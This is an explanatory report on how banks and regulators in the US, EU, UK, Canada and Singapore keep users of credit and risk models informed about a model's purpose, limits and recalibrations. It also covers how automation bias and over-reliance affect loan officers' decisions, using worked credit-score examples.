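# How financial firms keep users aware of an AI model's purpose and limits, and whether users over-trust it

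## Models in finance, their users and what recalibration changes

Banks, lenders and fund managers use models to decide who gets a loan, how much to hold in reserve against losses, which payments to stop and what to buy or sell. A model, in the broad sense, is a quantitative or AI system that turns data into an estimate, score, recommendation or text that someone uses to make a financial decision. US bank regulators use a narrower definition that excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. Whoever acts on the output is the model's user.

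Users learn by experience what a model's output means and where it tends to go wrong. But firms adjust their models as borrowers and markets change, and users' experience may then be out of date. This raises the questions of how firms keep users informed about what a model is for and where it fails, and whether users notice when its output is wrong.

### Uses and users

In 2026 such systems are common in finance, though many are still on trial. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 628 financial firms, AI suppliers and regulators for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Of the 352 financial firms, 74% had AI for customer support at the pilot stage or beyond, 57% for fraud detection, 54% for credit risk, and 52% for checks on money laundering and customers' identity. Except in fraud detection, most of these systems were being piloted or developed. Financial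 technology start-ups made up 203 of the firms, so the percentages reflect young companies more than established banks.

Credit scoring is the simplest case. A model turns an applicant's credit record into a score, and a loan officer compares it with a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes from reject to approve. When the process is fully automated, the user is the team that chose the cut-off.

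Risk models cover whole portfolios. They estimate how many borrowers will default or how much cash the bank may need, and risk managers use these estimates to set limits and reserves. Accountants use similar estimates to decide how much of a loan book to write off. Some trading models predict share prices from sources such as social media and satellite images, and others place large orders in small parts to move the price as little as possible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field by the audit office of the US Congress, covers both. The users of trading models are traders and portfolio managers, who may study a forecast before acting on it or may only supervise a program that trades by itself.

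Fraud and money-laundering detection systems scan payments and raise alerts, which an investigator clears or escalates. The investigator mostly sees what the system flags, so a case it misses may go unreviewed. A model that produces financial advice has two possible users: the adviser who passes on a recommendation and the customer who follows it.

Language-model assistants are the newest group. In 2025 GAO found one regional institution piloting a chatbot that answers employees' questions about policies and procedures, and a large institution testing tools that write code, summarise customer conversations and search legal documents. These tools usually give users fluent text without a number showing how likely it is to be wrong.

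### Purpose, limits, validation and override

A model's intended purpose is the set of decisions, products and people for which a firm built and approved it. Its limits are the known conditions in which its output is unreliable or it should not be used. For example, if a lender builds a score for salaried people applying for credit cards, an officer who consults it about a self-employed person's business loan is using it outside its intended purpose, even though the score looks the same on screen. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) tells US banks that even a sound model with accurate output can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

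In validation, people independent enough to object check whether a model works for its intended purpose. The Federal Reserve says that people who challenge a model also need the expertise to criticise it and enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. For example, a loan officer overrides a credit score when she approves an applicant below the cut-off because she has seen a new employment contract that is not yet in the credit record. Nobody knows whether she was right until the borrower repays or defaults.

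### Kinds of update

When a firm announces a model update, it may have made any of several kinds of change, which differ in how much of a user's experience with the earlier version still applies.

Recalibration adjusts a model's parameters, or the mapping from its score to an estimate of risk, without building a new model. The simplest form changes only the level of risk assigned to each score and keeps the ranking of borrowers the same.

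Retraining fits the same type of model to newer data. The inputs and the screen may look identical, but individual borrowers change rank, and no single formula converts every old score to the new one. Retraining isn't sharply distinct from recalibration, since both change parameters. For a user, the practical test is whether the ranking of cases has changed.

Replacement swaps the old model for a different one, which may use different inputs. The new model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Researchers measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

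Manual adjustment, which bankers call an overlay, changes a model's output but not the model itself. After a flood, for example, a risk committee might add two percentage points to every default estimate in the district. An overlay applies to a whole class of cases by policy, whereas an override is one person's decision about one case. A loan officer who sees only the final figure cannot tell that the committee has already allowed for the flood, and may allow for it again.

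A supplier's new version may technically be any of these, but the supplier decides when to release it and knows what has changed. The bank may never receive the underlying code, data or method, as the Federal Reserve notes. This dependence is widespread. A third of the AI uses that UK firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) came from third parties. In a newer survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside foundation models. These are general-purpose models, such as large language models, that the developer updates on its own schedule, so an employee's tool can change without the bank doing anything.

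Recalibration deserves the most attention because firms have good reason to do it often. *When to Rebuild or When to Recalibrate Scorecards* (Jung, Thomas and So, 2017) describes how scorecards, the points systems behind many credit scores, "age" as applicants, the economy and lenders' policies change. The paper covers 21 scenarios in which a rebuild cost 30 to 180 times as much as a recalibration. Recalibrating by moving the cut-off was the most profitable response in 66% to 84% of cases, and rebuilding was in 14% to 32%.

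### A credit-score example

Take an invented lender. Its score of 600 means odds of 19 good loans to 1 bad one, which is a default rate of 1 in 20, or 5%. Every 20 points double the odds, so 620 means 38 to 1 and 580 means 9.5 to 1. Lenders commonly build such scales with a formula that Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, set out. With this lender's numbers it reads:

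score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × (ln(odds) − ln(19))

Here "odds" is the number of good loans per bad loan, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 inside the bracket, which raises the score by 20 points.

The loan officer approves borrowers who score 600 or above. Then the economy worsens, and every borrower's odds of default double. Someone who scored 600 now has odds of 9.5 to 1 in favor of repaying, a default risk of 1 in 10.5, or about 9.5%. When the lender's analysts discover this, they can recalibrate in two ways.

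Analysts can keep the same score scale when they recalibrate a model. The borrower still gets 600, and the analysts change only the table that translates scores into risk. A loan officer who doesn't know about the new table sees nothing different on her screen. If she keeps approving loans at 600, she takes almost twice the risk she thinks she is taking. To keep the riskiest loan she approves at 5% risk, she has to raise her cut-off to 620.

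Or they can reset the scale so that each score means what it did before. A score of 600 again means odds of 19 to 1, and the same borrower drops to 580. The officer should then leave her cut-off where it is, and she will reject more people, as the lender wants.

| | Before | After, scale kept | After, scale reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same borrower's score | 600 | 600 | 580 |
| Odds at a score of 600 | 19:1 | 9.5:1 | 19:1 |
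| Default risk at a score of 600 | 5% | about 9.5% | 5% |
| Cut-off that holds the risk at 5% | 600 | 620 | 600 |

The two methods have the same effect on the lender's accounts. Jung and colleagues state more generally that moving the cut-off on a fixed scale is equivalent to moving the scale under a fixed cut-off. But the officer needs opposite instructions in the two cases. A change notice tells users what changed in a model, what its output now means and what they must do differently. If the lender kept the scale, the notice has to tell her that the scores look the same but the risk behind them is higher, so the cut-off must rise to 620. If the lender reset the scale, the notice has to tell her that a score means what it did before, that every customer has lost 20 points because of the reset and not because of anything they did, and that the cut-off stays the same.

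Mixing the two up is costly. An officer who moves the cutoff to 620 on the reset scale requires repayment odds of 38 to 1 and turns away applicants the lender wanted, those with default risks between about 2.6% and 5%. A rule that triggers a review whenever a customer's score drops 20 points would flag every customer in the loan book.

Business staff often ask for each value of a new score to carry the same odds as it did under the old one because, as Sinay and colleagues explain, this limits disruption and makes the score easier to interpret. The match is only approximate. In their data, they wanted a score of 650 to carry odds of 4.7 to 1. Loans scoring around 650 had odds of 6.6 to 1 under the usual linear method and 4.3 to 1 under their improved method. An assurance that a score still means what it did before can therefore be inaccurate, even when given in good faith.

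Real changes are also less uniform than the one in the example, where everybody's odds moved by the same factor. Jung and colleagues tracked the relation between score and odds month by month for two million credit cards over 2002 and 2003. The slope of the line fell from 0.0269 to 0.0103, so doubling the odds took about 26 points at the start and about 67 at the end. After a change like that, no single shift of the cut-off restores the old meaning of every score, and a notice that gives one corrected number would mislead anyone using another part of the scale.

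### Trusting too much and too little

A change notice does not help a user who has stopped weighing the model's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite contrary evidence. Psychologists first studied it in settings such as aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two errors. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong output, as when a loan officer approves a loan based on a score even though the payslip in front of her contradicts the income used to calculate it. In an error of omission, the user overlooks a problem because the system raised no alert, as when a payments clerk approves an odd transfer that the fraud filter did not flag.

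*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with the help of software alerts. Correct support cut their errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a prescribing error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without it. Errors of omission (missing a problem the software didn't flag) outnumbered errors of commission (following incorrect advice), but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions, so the experiment doesn't establish that missing alerts are generally more dangerous than incorrect ones.

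Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The experiment involved medicine rather than lending and used no real AI product, but users see a roughly similar run of good output followed by bad when a model that used to work has drifted.

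Over-reliance and under-reliance are narrower terms. Over-reliance is accepting a model's recommendation when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

One source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists causes of under-reliance that include overestimating one's own ability and distrusting a machine after its past errors. This distrust matters when a model is updated, because an officer who saw the old version fail may keep rejecting the corrected one.

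In a second invented example, a model answers 90 of 100 yes/no cases correctly, and a reviewer checks every one. She accepts 8 of the 10 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 80%. She accepts 88 of the 90 right answers and rejects the other 2, so her under-reliance is about 2%. Since each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. The final decisions are therefore right in 88 + 2 = 90 cases, the same number as without her review, because she corrected two of the model's mistakes and overturned two of its correct answers.

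A manager who saw only that the reviewer agreed with the model 96% of the time could not tell whether her work was excellent. If a model is right 90% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 90% of the time. The manager could not judge her work from the override rate alone either, because half of her four overrides were mistakes.

The 80% may also overstate over-reliance, because the reviewer might have made the same errors without any model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts over-reliance only when a user's first decision was right and she changed it to follow wrong advice. If her first decision already agreed with the advice, nobody can infer reliance. If the reviewer had written down her own answers before seeing the model's, and five of the eight had been wrong, only the other three would show the model's influence. Banks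 that show staff the recommendation first cannot make this comparison, because they have no record of what staff would have decided alone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Laws and supervisory guidance establish what firms must or should record and tell users, but they are not evidence that a loan officer read any of it. Firms' own accounts, in annual reports or published principles, reveal somewhat more about practice, but firms choose what to include, and describing a process does not show how well it works.

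Investigators can compel a firm to hand over internal documents, so they can reconstruct who knew what about a model change and when. But they open cases because something went wrong, and a handful of such cases cannot show how often changes go wrong elsewhere.

Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether, for example, a change notice causes people to decide better, because the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can vary one thing at a time. But they are less realistic than field studies. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Field studies follow real staff and customers with real money, but the right answer is often unknown, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Firms also seldom introduce a model at random, so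 a change in results may have come from something else that changed at the same time.

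## What regulators ask firms to record and tell users

Regulators in the US, the EU, the UK, Canada and Singapore all want financial firms to be able to show what each model is for and where it fails. They differ in how firmly they ask, which models they cover, and whether users such as loan officers must be told when a model changes.

### The US guidance of April 2026

The US Federal Reserve issued new guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The guidance, which bankers call SR 26-2 after its Federal Reserve number, replaced SR 11-7, the standard since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guide to examining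 credit scoring models.

The agencies advise developers to begin with a clear statement of purpose, which guides the choice of data, method and tests. If a bank later extends the model to another use, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to analyse that use and its limits and to review the existing controls. For instance, a lender that built a score for salaried card applicants would test it on self-employed borrowers before using it for their business loans.

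The agencies write that effective use "depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations". They expect validators to find those limits and clarify appropriate use, and they say users benefit from understanding and communicating the limits. They are more specific about cases where a bank urgently needs a model and starts using it before validation is complete. Sound practice then includes telling "relevant stakeholders" about the limits and deciding whether to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The agencies do not define "relevant stakeholders". The phrase seems to cover a loan officer who acts on the model's score, but a bank could take it to mean its risk committee.

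The agencies mention recalibration only as a remedy that banks generally consider, along with adjustment and redevelopment, when a model's results stray from expectations. They do not mention telling users afterwards. The invented lender that kept its score scale could follow this guidance closely and still leave its loan officer using the old cut-off.

The agencies say little about records. They call a model inventory "common industry practice" and want it to contain enough information for the bank to understand its risks, model by model and overall. They say "adequate" documentation helps a bank operate without interruption and track recommendations and exceptions.

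The same principles apply to models from suppliers. Banks should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and document and justify any customisation. The agencies do not ask banks to get advance notice of a supplier's changes to the model.

The guidance is not binding, and the word "should" appears in it only once, in the footnote on tools it does not cover. Failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. They expect it to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks whose models are unusually widespread or complex, or whose business goes beyond traditional community banking. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and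 agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore does not cover the language-model assistants that banks are now testing.

### What the 2011 guidance asked for

SR 11-7 was longer and firmer, and more of it concerned users.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Development begins with a clear statement of purpose | The same, with "generally" added |
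| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limits and its key assumptions | "Adequate", with no particular reader in mind |
| Unrepresentative data | Developers track and analyse the problem so that users know the possible limits | Developers assess data quality and relevance; no mention of users |
| Incomplete validation | The bank fully informs senior management of the limits | The bank informs relevant stakeholders of the limits |
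| Reports to decision makers | Clear to people who are not modellers; a range of estimates can help | No equivalent |
| Objections from users | Useful, but often weak or one-sided | Useful |
| Overrides | Banks analyse them | No equivalent |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one, including recently retired models | "Common industry practice", for models in development or in use |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |

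The weaker standard of documentation is probably the largest loss for users. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter that introduced SR 11-7, contained a standard that a bank could test by giving the file to someone who had never seen the model and checking whether she understood how it worked and where it failed. Nobody can test whether documentation is "adequate" without first deciding who has to be able to use it.

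The passage on data is also weaker now. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC were particularly concerned about data from outside suppliers, which may describe borrowers quite unlike the bank's own. They wanted developers to analyse such mismatches "so that users are aware of potential limitations".

The agencies also dropped a warning about users' motives. In 2011 they wrote that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may think model risk is low just because decisions based on the model appear favourable. For example, if the economy worsens before a lender recalibrates its model, the old cut-off lets a loan officer with a sales target keep lending as before, so she has little reason to ask whether a score of 600 still means a 5% default risk. In the 2026 guidance, the agencies still encourage banks to learn from users' feedback but no longer tell them to be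 wary of it.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, lists override analysis among the procedures that the agencies no longer discuss in detail. The 2011 guidance treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need redevelopment. Developers could learn from this analysis about faults that loan officers had noticed in a model.

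The new guidance does go further in one respect. The 2011 letter called for senior management to know a model's limits when a bank lacked the means to validate it fully, whereas "relevant stakeholders" in the new guidance can include people lower down. Orrick also mentions complaints that the old guidance was leading to more prescriptive demands than the agencies had intended, especially at community banks. The old guidance asked banks to log all changes to a model's code so that auditors could trace them, but like the new guidance, it didn't provide for notifying users, such as loan officers who might need to move a cut-off after a change.

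### Generative AI and the missing request for information

In April the agencies announced that they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned on 12 June, and it does not appear to have come out since. The FDIC did publish a separate request, but it concerns the agency's examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

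According to CNA's anonymous sources, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks about human oversight of AI, and a central concern was that systems might do or access more than they are meant to. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not suit language models, but created a risk by not replacing it. It also argues that calling a text guidance may not make it optional, because GAO, Congress's audit office, found that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That finding is weaker support than the article suggests, because the Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include guidance that nobody can enforce.

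The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that banks' controls could depend more on the consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

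Under the OCC's AI supervisory framework, examiners may look at a system's authorised uses and users and at whether its scope has drifted, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the OCC's view that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications can change its behaviour. For high-consequence uses, examiners may also consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework also covers changes that suppliers make to AI functions, and National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks address material changes in their contracts. But the framework creates no new requirements,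 and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The guide matters for the many small banks below the $30 billion threshold.

### The EU AI Act

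The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding and carries fines for breaches. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" uses. In finance, these are systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, set their credit scores, or assess risk and set prices for their life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt, and the legislators stated that models for calculating banks' and insurers' capital should not count as high-risk either. Models that score companies, pick shares or forecast a bank's cash needs are not listed as high-risk. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for these financial uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

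The Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and a bank that builds one for itself is both.

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, and the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. The instructions must also give deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

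The instructions must describe any changes to the system and its performance that the provider fixed in advance at the first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Suppose a provider plans to re-estimate the default rate behind each score every quarter, within stated bounds. If it included this plan in the assessment, the instructions must describe it, so the bank knows from the start that the default rate behind a score of 600 will change. But the description doesn't tell the bank that the rates changed last Tuesday and that its cut-off now has to be 620.

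An unplanned change that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes covered by the original plan do not require one. This gives providers a reason to describe likely recalibrations early, but they may be tempted to describe them so broadly that users learn little.

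Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias.

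Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, so a loan applicant has an explicit right to know that the lender uses one. The loan officer's knowledge of the system's limits depends on her training.

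### Can a duty of awareness be enforced?

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the automation-bias duty as a duty to print a warning. The duty may also not cover the people who could do most to reduce the bias. Article 14 addresses providers, who control the interface and the instructions, but workload, task complexity, tiredness and accountability also contribute to automation bias and depend largely on the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26 should be read as requiring deployers to address the bias too, since overseers can hardly have the "necessary" training if nobody has told them about it. They consider this reading plausible, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

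It is harder to prove whether a user was aware of a model's purpose and limits. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision is weak evidence about it, since an officer can approve a bad loan for many reasons. Psychologists usually establish a bias through experiments with many decisions, and repeating a bank's review process as an experiment after a dispute would be slow and expensive.

A court would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider promises that its system will select every group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interviews, the ratio is 75%, which is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may still consider the process fair, and a court would apply non-discrimination law, which relies less on such statistics. Lending decisions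 are somewhat easier to assess because borrowers eventually repay or default, but one default does not show that a 5% estimate of default risk was wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier answer part of this objection by reading the duty more strictly. Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, so in their view a provider who warns overseers but never checks whether the warning works has not complied. Evidence of automation bias would then be evidence of a breach, for which the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Experts could examine, for example, what overseers had learned about the bias and how quickly they made decisions. If a loan officer confirmed 200 recommendations in an hour, an expert would have good grounds to doubt her oversight without knowing what she was thinking.

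A bank could also collect statistical evidence of automation bias before any dispute. Suppose it plants 50 files with known errors in an officer's normal work, and comparable staff working without the model missed 30% of such errors in past tests. Without automation bias, she would be expected to miss about 15, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 if the files are independent. If she misses 30, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing an oversight arrangement for automation bias could become the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

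None of this shows that awareness changes behaviour. Reading about automation bias does not make an officer less tired or busy. The European Commission's experiment on human oversight, described in a later section, provides more direct evidence of what overseers do. Laux and Ruschemeier want the duty to cover measures that reduce the bias, whether or not those measures raise awareness. They also propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to the current state of research, so that providers would have to keep up with new findings about what works.

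Because the Act names only one bias and does not mention under-reliance, providers might design systems that encourage overseers to reject too many recommendations. A bank would then lose good business, and some creditworthy applicants would not get loans. Laux and Ruschemeier think the legislators may have accepted such errors to keep humans in charge of decisions.

The best case for the duty is therefore that it gives authorities a reason to demand tests and records. If it requires only a paragraph in a manual, providers will easily meet it, and there is little reason to expect it to change loan officers' decisions.

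Laux and Ruschemeier identify a further gap in Article 6, which lets providers assess for themselves whether a listed system poses no significant risk. A provider can reach that conclusion because, for example, the system does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Automation bias is a problem in these cases because a tool that only supports a decision can end up determining it. The gap is smaller for consumer lending, since a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, and scoring someone's creditworthiness is normally profiling.

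### The SCHUFA ruling

Over-reliance can also change the legal status of a decision. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave her only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing, except in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents.

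In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can hold even when the person responsible for the loan has real power to decide otherwise, because what matters is how the whole process works. They conclude that a bank could meet every requirement of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, including making its staff aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

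Two lenders could buy the same score, follow identical written procedures and give their loan officers the same authority. At the first, officers examine payslips and contracts and regularly depart from the score. At the second, a low score almost always leads to a refusal, so the ruling is much more likely to apply. Records of overrides could help distinguish the two, but a high rate of agreement with the score would not be conclusive.

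The ruling protects applicants. It does not require anyone to tell loan officers about a model's limits, but it gives lenders a reason to find out whether their officers really use their own judgment.

### Internal rating models

Some EU banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against loans. The Capital Requirements Regulation requires them to get their supervisor's permission first. The models' ratings must also play an essential role in the bank's credit approvals and risk management, so both loan officers and capital specialists use them.

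These banks must document the design and operation of their rating systems. For statistical models, the documentation must identify any circumstances in which the model does not work effectively. The documentation must also record major changes to the rating process, so that a supervisor can identify those made since its last review. A bank needs permission before making a material change to a rating system, and must notify the supervisor of all other changes. Senior managers must notify the board or one of its committees of material changes that will significantly affect how the rating systems operate. These notices required by the Regulation go to supervisors and directors rather than to the models' users.

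Its rules on overrides are stricter than anything in the US guidance. A bank must specify when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who may approve this. It must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans perform, including the results for each person. Suppose an officer moves 200 borrowers into a better grade because she thinks the model overstates their risk. If they later default at about the rate the model predicted, her overrides probably added nothing, but if they default far less often, the model may not account for something she can see.

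Banks must also document how staff should combine their judgment with the model's results, and that judgment must account for relevant information the model does not use. The document could stop an officer from adjusting again for something an overlay already covers, but only if it is up to date and she can read it.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Since May 2024, it has applied supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects their model inventories to compare each model's intended use with its actual use and to give the boundaries within which the bank expects acceptable performance. That comparison could reveal misuse that a list of intended uses would miss. The PRA also expects banks to document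 and justify overlays, which are adjustments to a model's output.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks and explicitly covers models that use AI and machine learning. The office wants firms' model inventories to include each model's approved uses and limitations.

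In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore began consulting on guidelines for AI risk management. It proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the final version. The draft applies to financial institutions generally and includes generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out of their guidance. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would also have to manage changes to a system after putting it into use.

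### Who has to hear about a change

Suppose the invented lender recalibrates its model but keeps the old scale, so its loan officer has to move her cut-off from 600 to 620. Under both the old and new US guidance, the lender would be expected to keep good records, but neither text specifically calls for a message to the loan officer. If the score were part of an EU bank's internal rating system, the bank would have to notify its supervisor, and perhaps its board, and document the change if it was major. The UK, Canadian and Singaporean regulators also focus on inventories, approvals and monitoring.

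The AI Act comes closest to requiring suppliers to tell users when the meaning of a score changes. Article 13 requires instructions for use to be correct and to enable the deployer to interpret the output. If the instructions still give the default risk at a score of 600 as 5% when it has risen to about 9.5%, a supplier that doesn't correct them would seem to breach that article. This follows from the general duty, since the Act doesn't set a procedure for announcing each recalibration.

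The supplier's duty also extends only to the bank, because the deployer is normally the organisation, not the individual officer. The bank must then ensure that its overseers have the necessary competence and training, which should include knowing what a score currently means. But the Act does not set a deadline for passing on the new cut-off or require anyone to check that the officer has understood it. If the bank built the model itself, it is both provider and deployer, and the officer depends on one department telling another.

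## What firms say they document and communicate

Banks document their models extensively, but mostly for other specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), describes these records in detail, based on a review of selected banks in mid-2024. MAS was looking for good practices to share across the industry, and it refers to "most banks" or "some banks" without giving numbers. The paper is therefore better evidence of what careful banks do than of average practice.

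### One recalibration in a lender's records

The invented lender kept its score scale when default odds doubled, and it now needs its loan officer to approve at 620 instead of 600. It has the kinds of record that MAS found at banks, plus a user guide, a change notice and an override policy, none of which MAS discusses.

| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | Does it reach the loan officer? |
|---|---|---|---|
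| Inventory entry | The manager who owns the model | Risk managers and auditors | No, though it lists her team as users |
| Development document | Developers | Validators and later developers | No |
| List of limits | Developers and validators | The model's owner | Only if someone copies it into the user guide |
| Validation report | Validators | The model's owner and the risk committee | No |
| Approval | The risk committee | Developers and auditors | No |
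| Change log | Developers | Developers and auditors | No |
| User guide | The model's owner | Loan officers | Yes, but it may be out of date |
| Change notice | The model's owner | Loan officers | Yes, if someone writes one |
| Training material | Risk and training staff | New users | Yes, before she first uses the model |
| Override policy | The credit policy team | Loan officers and their managers | Yes |

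At the banks in the review, an inventory entry generally listed the model's purpose, scope of use, approvals, links to other systems, and the people connected with it, including its users. The lender can use the list of users to decide who should get a notice, and the links to find other systems with 600 written into a rule, such as a collections system that phones customers who score below it. A few banks still kept their inventories in spreadsheets, which MAS considers more likely to go out of date.

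Banks generally wanted the development document to have enough detail for an independent party to reproduce the model, including the data sources, the code, the software versions and even the random numbers used to start training. A loan officer, by contrast, only needs to know the default risk at a score of 600, and a document can meet the reproducibility standard without giving her that number in a usable form. Most banks made developers follow a template, so a bank could add a page for users to the template and get one for every new model.

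Developers look for a model's limits by checking its errors for patterns, testing groups of customers separately, and trying inputs outside the range of its training data. Suppose the lender's developers find that the score still understates the risk of applicants who changed jobs in the past six months. A loan officer looking at an applicant's payslip could use this finding immediately, but it is recorded in a document written for validators.

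The amount of checking that follows varies by bank. One bank in the review had independent validators examine all its AI. Most of the others used independent validators only for higher-risk models and let fellow developers, usually from the same unit or reporting line, review the rest.

A recalibration is most likely to escape users' notice at the approval stage. Most banks required their control functions to approve significant changes in advance. MAS gives a new model architecture or training technique as examples of significant changes, whereas retraining on newer data may need only a check that the model still performs as expected. The lender's new risk table would count as minor by that standard, even though it is a major change for the loan officer. To catch such cases, a bank could ask whether each change requires any user to do something differently.

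Banks also kept version records of code, data and model parameters so that they could restore an earlier version. Users need to be told when this happens too. If the lender decides in August that the recalibration was a mistake and restores the old table, the officer has to go back to 600.

Some banks let certain models update themselves, for example in fraud detection, where criminals keep changing their methods. They set limits in advance, for example allowing retraining on newer data but not a new design, and monitored these models more strictly. Automatic updates may happen without anyone writing to users, so a bank would have to automate the notice too, for instance by sending one whenever the risk at the cut-off moves by more than a percentage point. Self-updating models are still rare in the UK, making up 2% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's 2024 survey.

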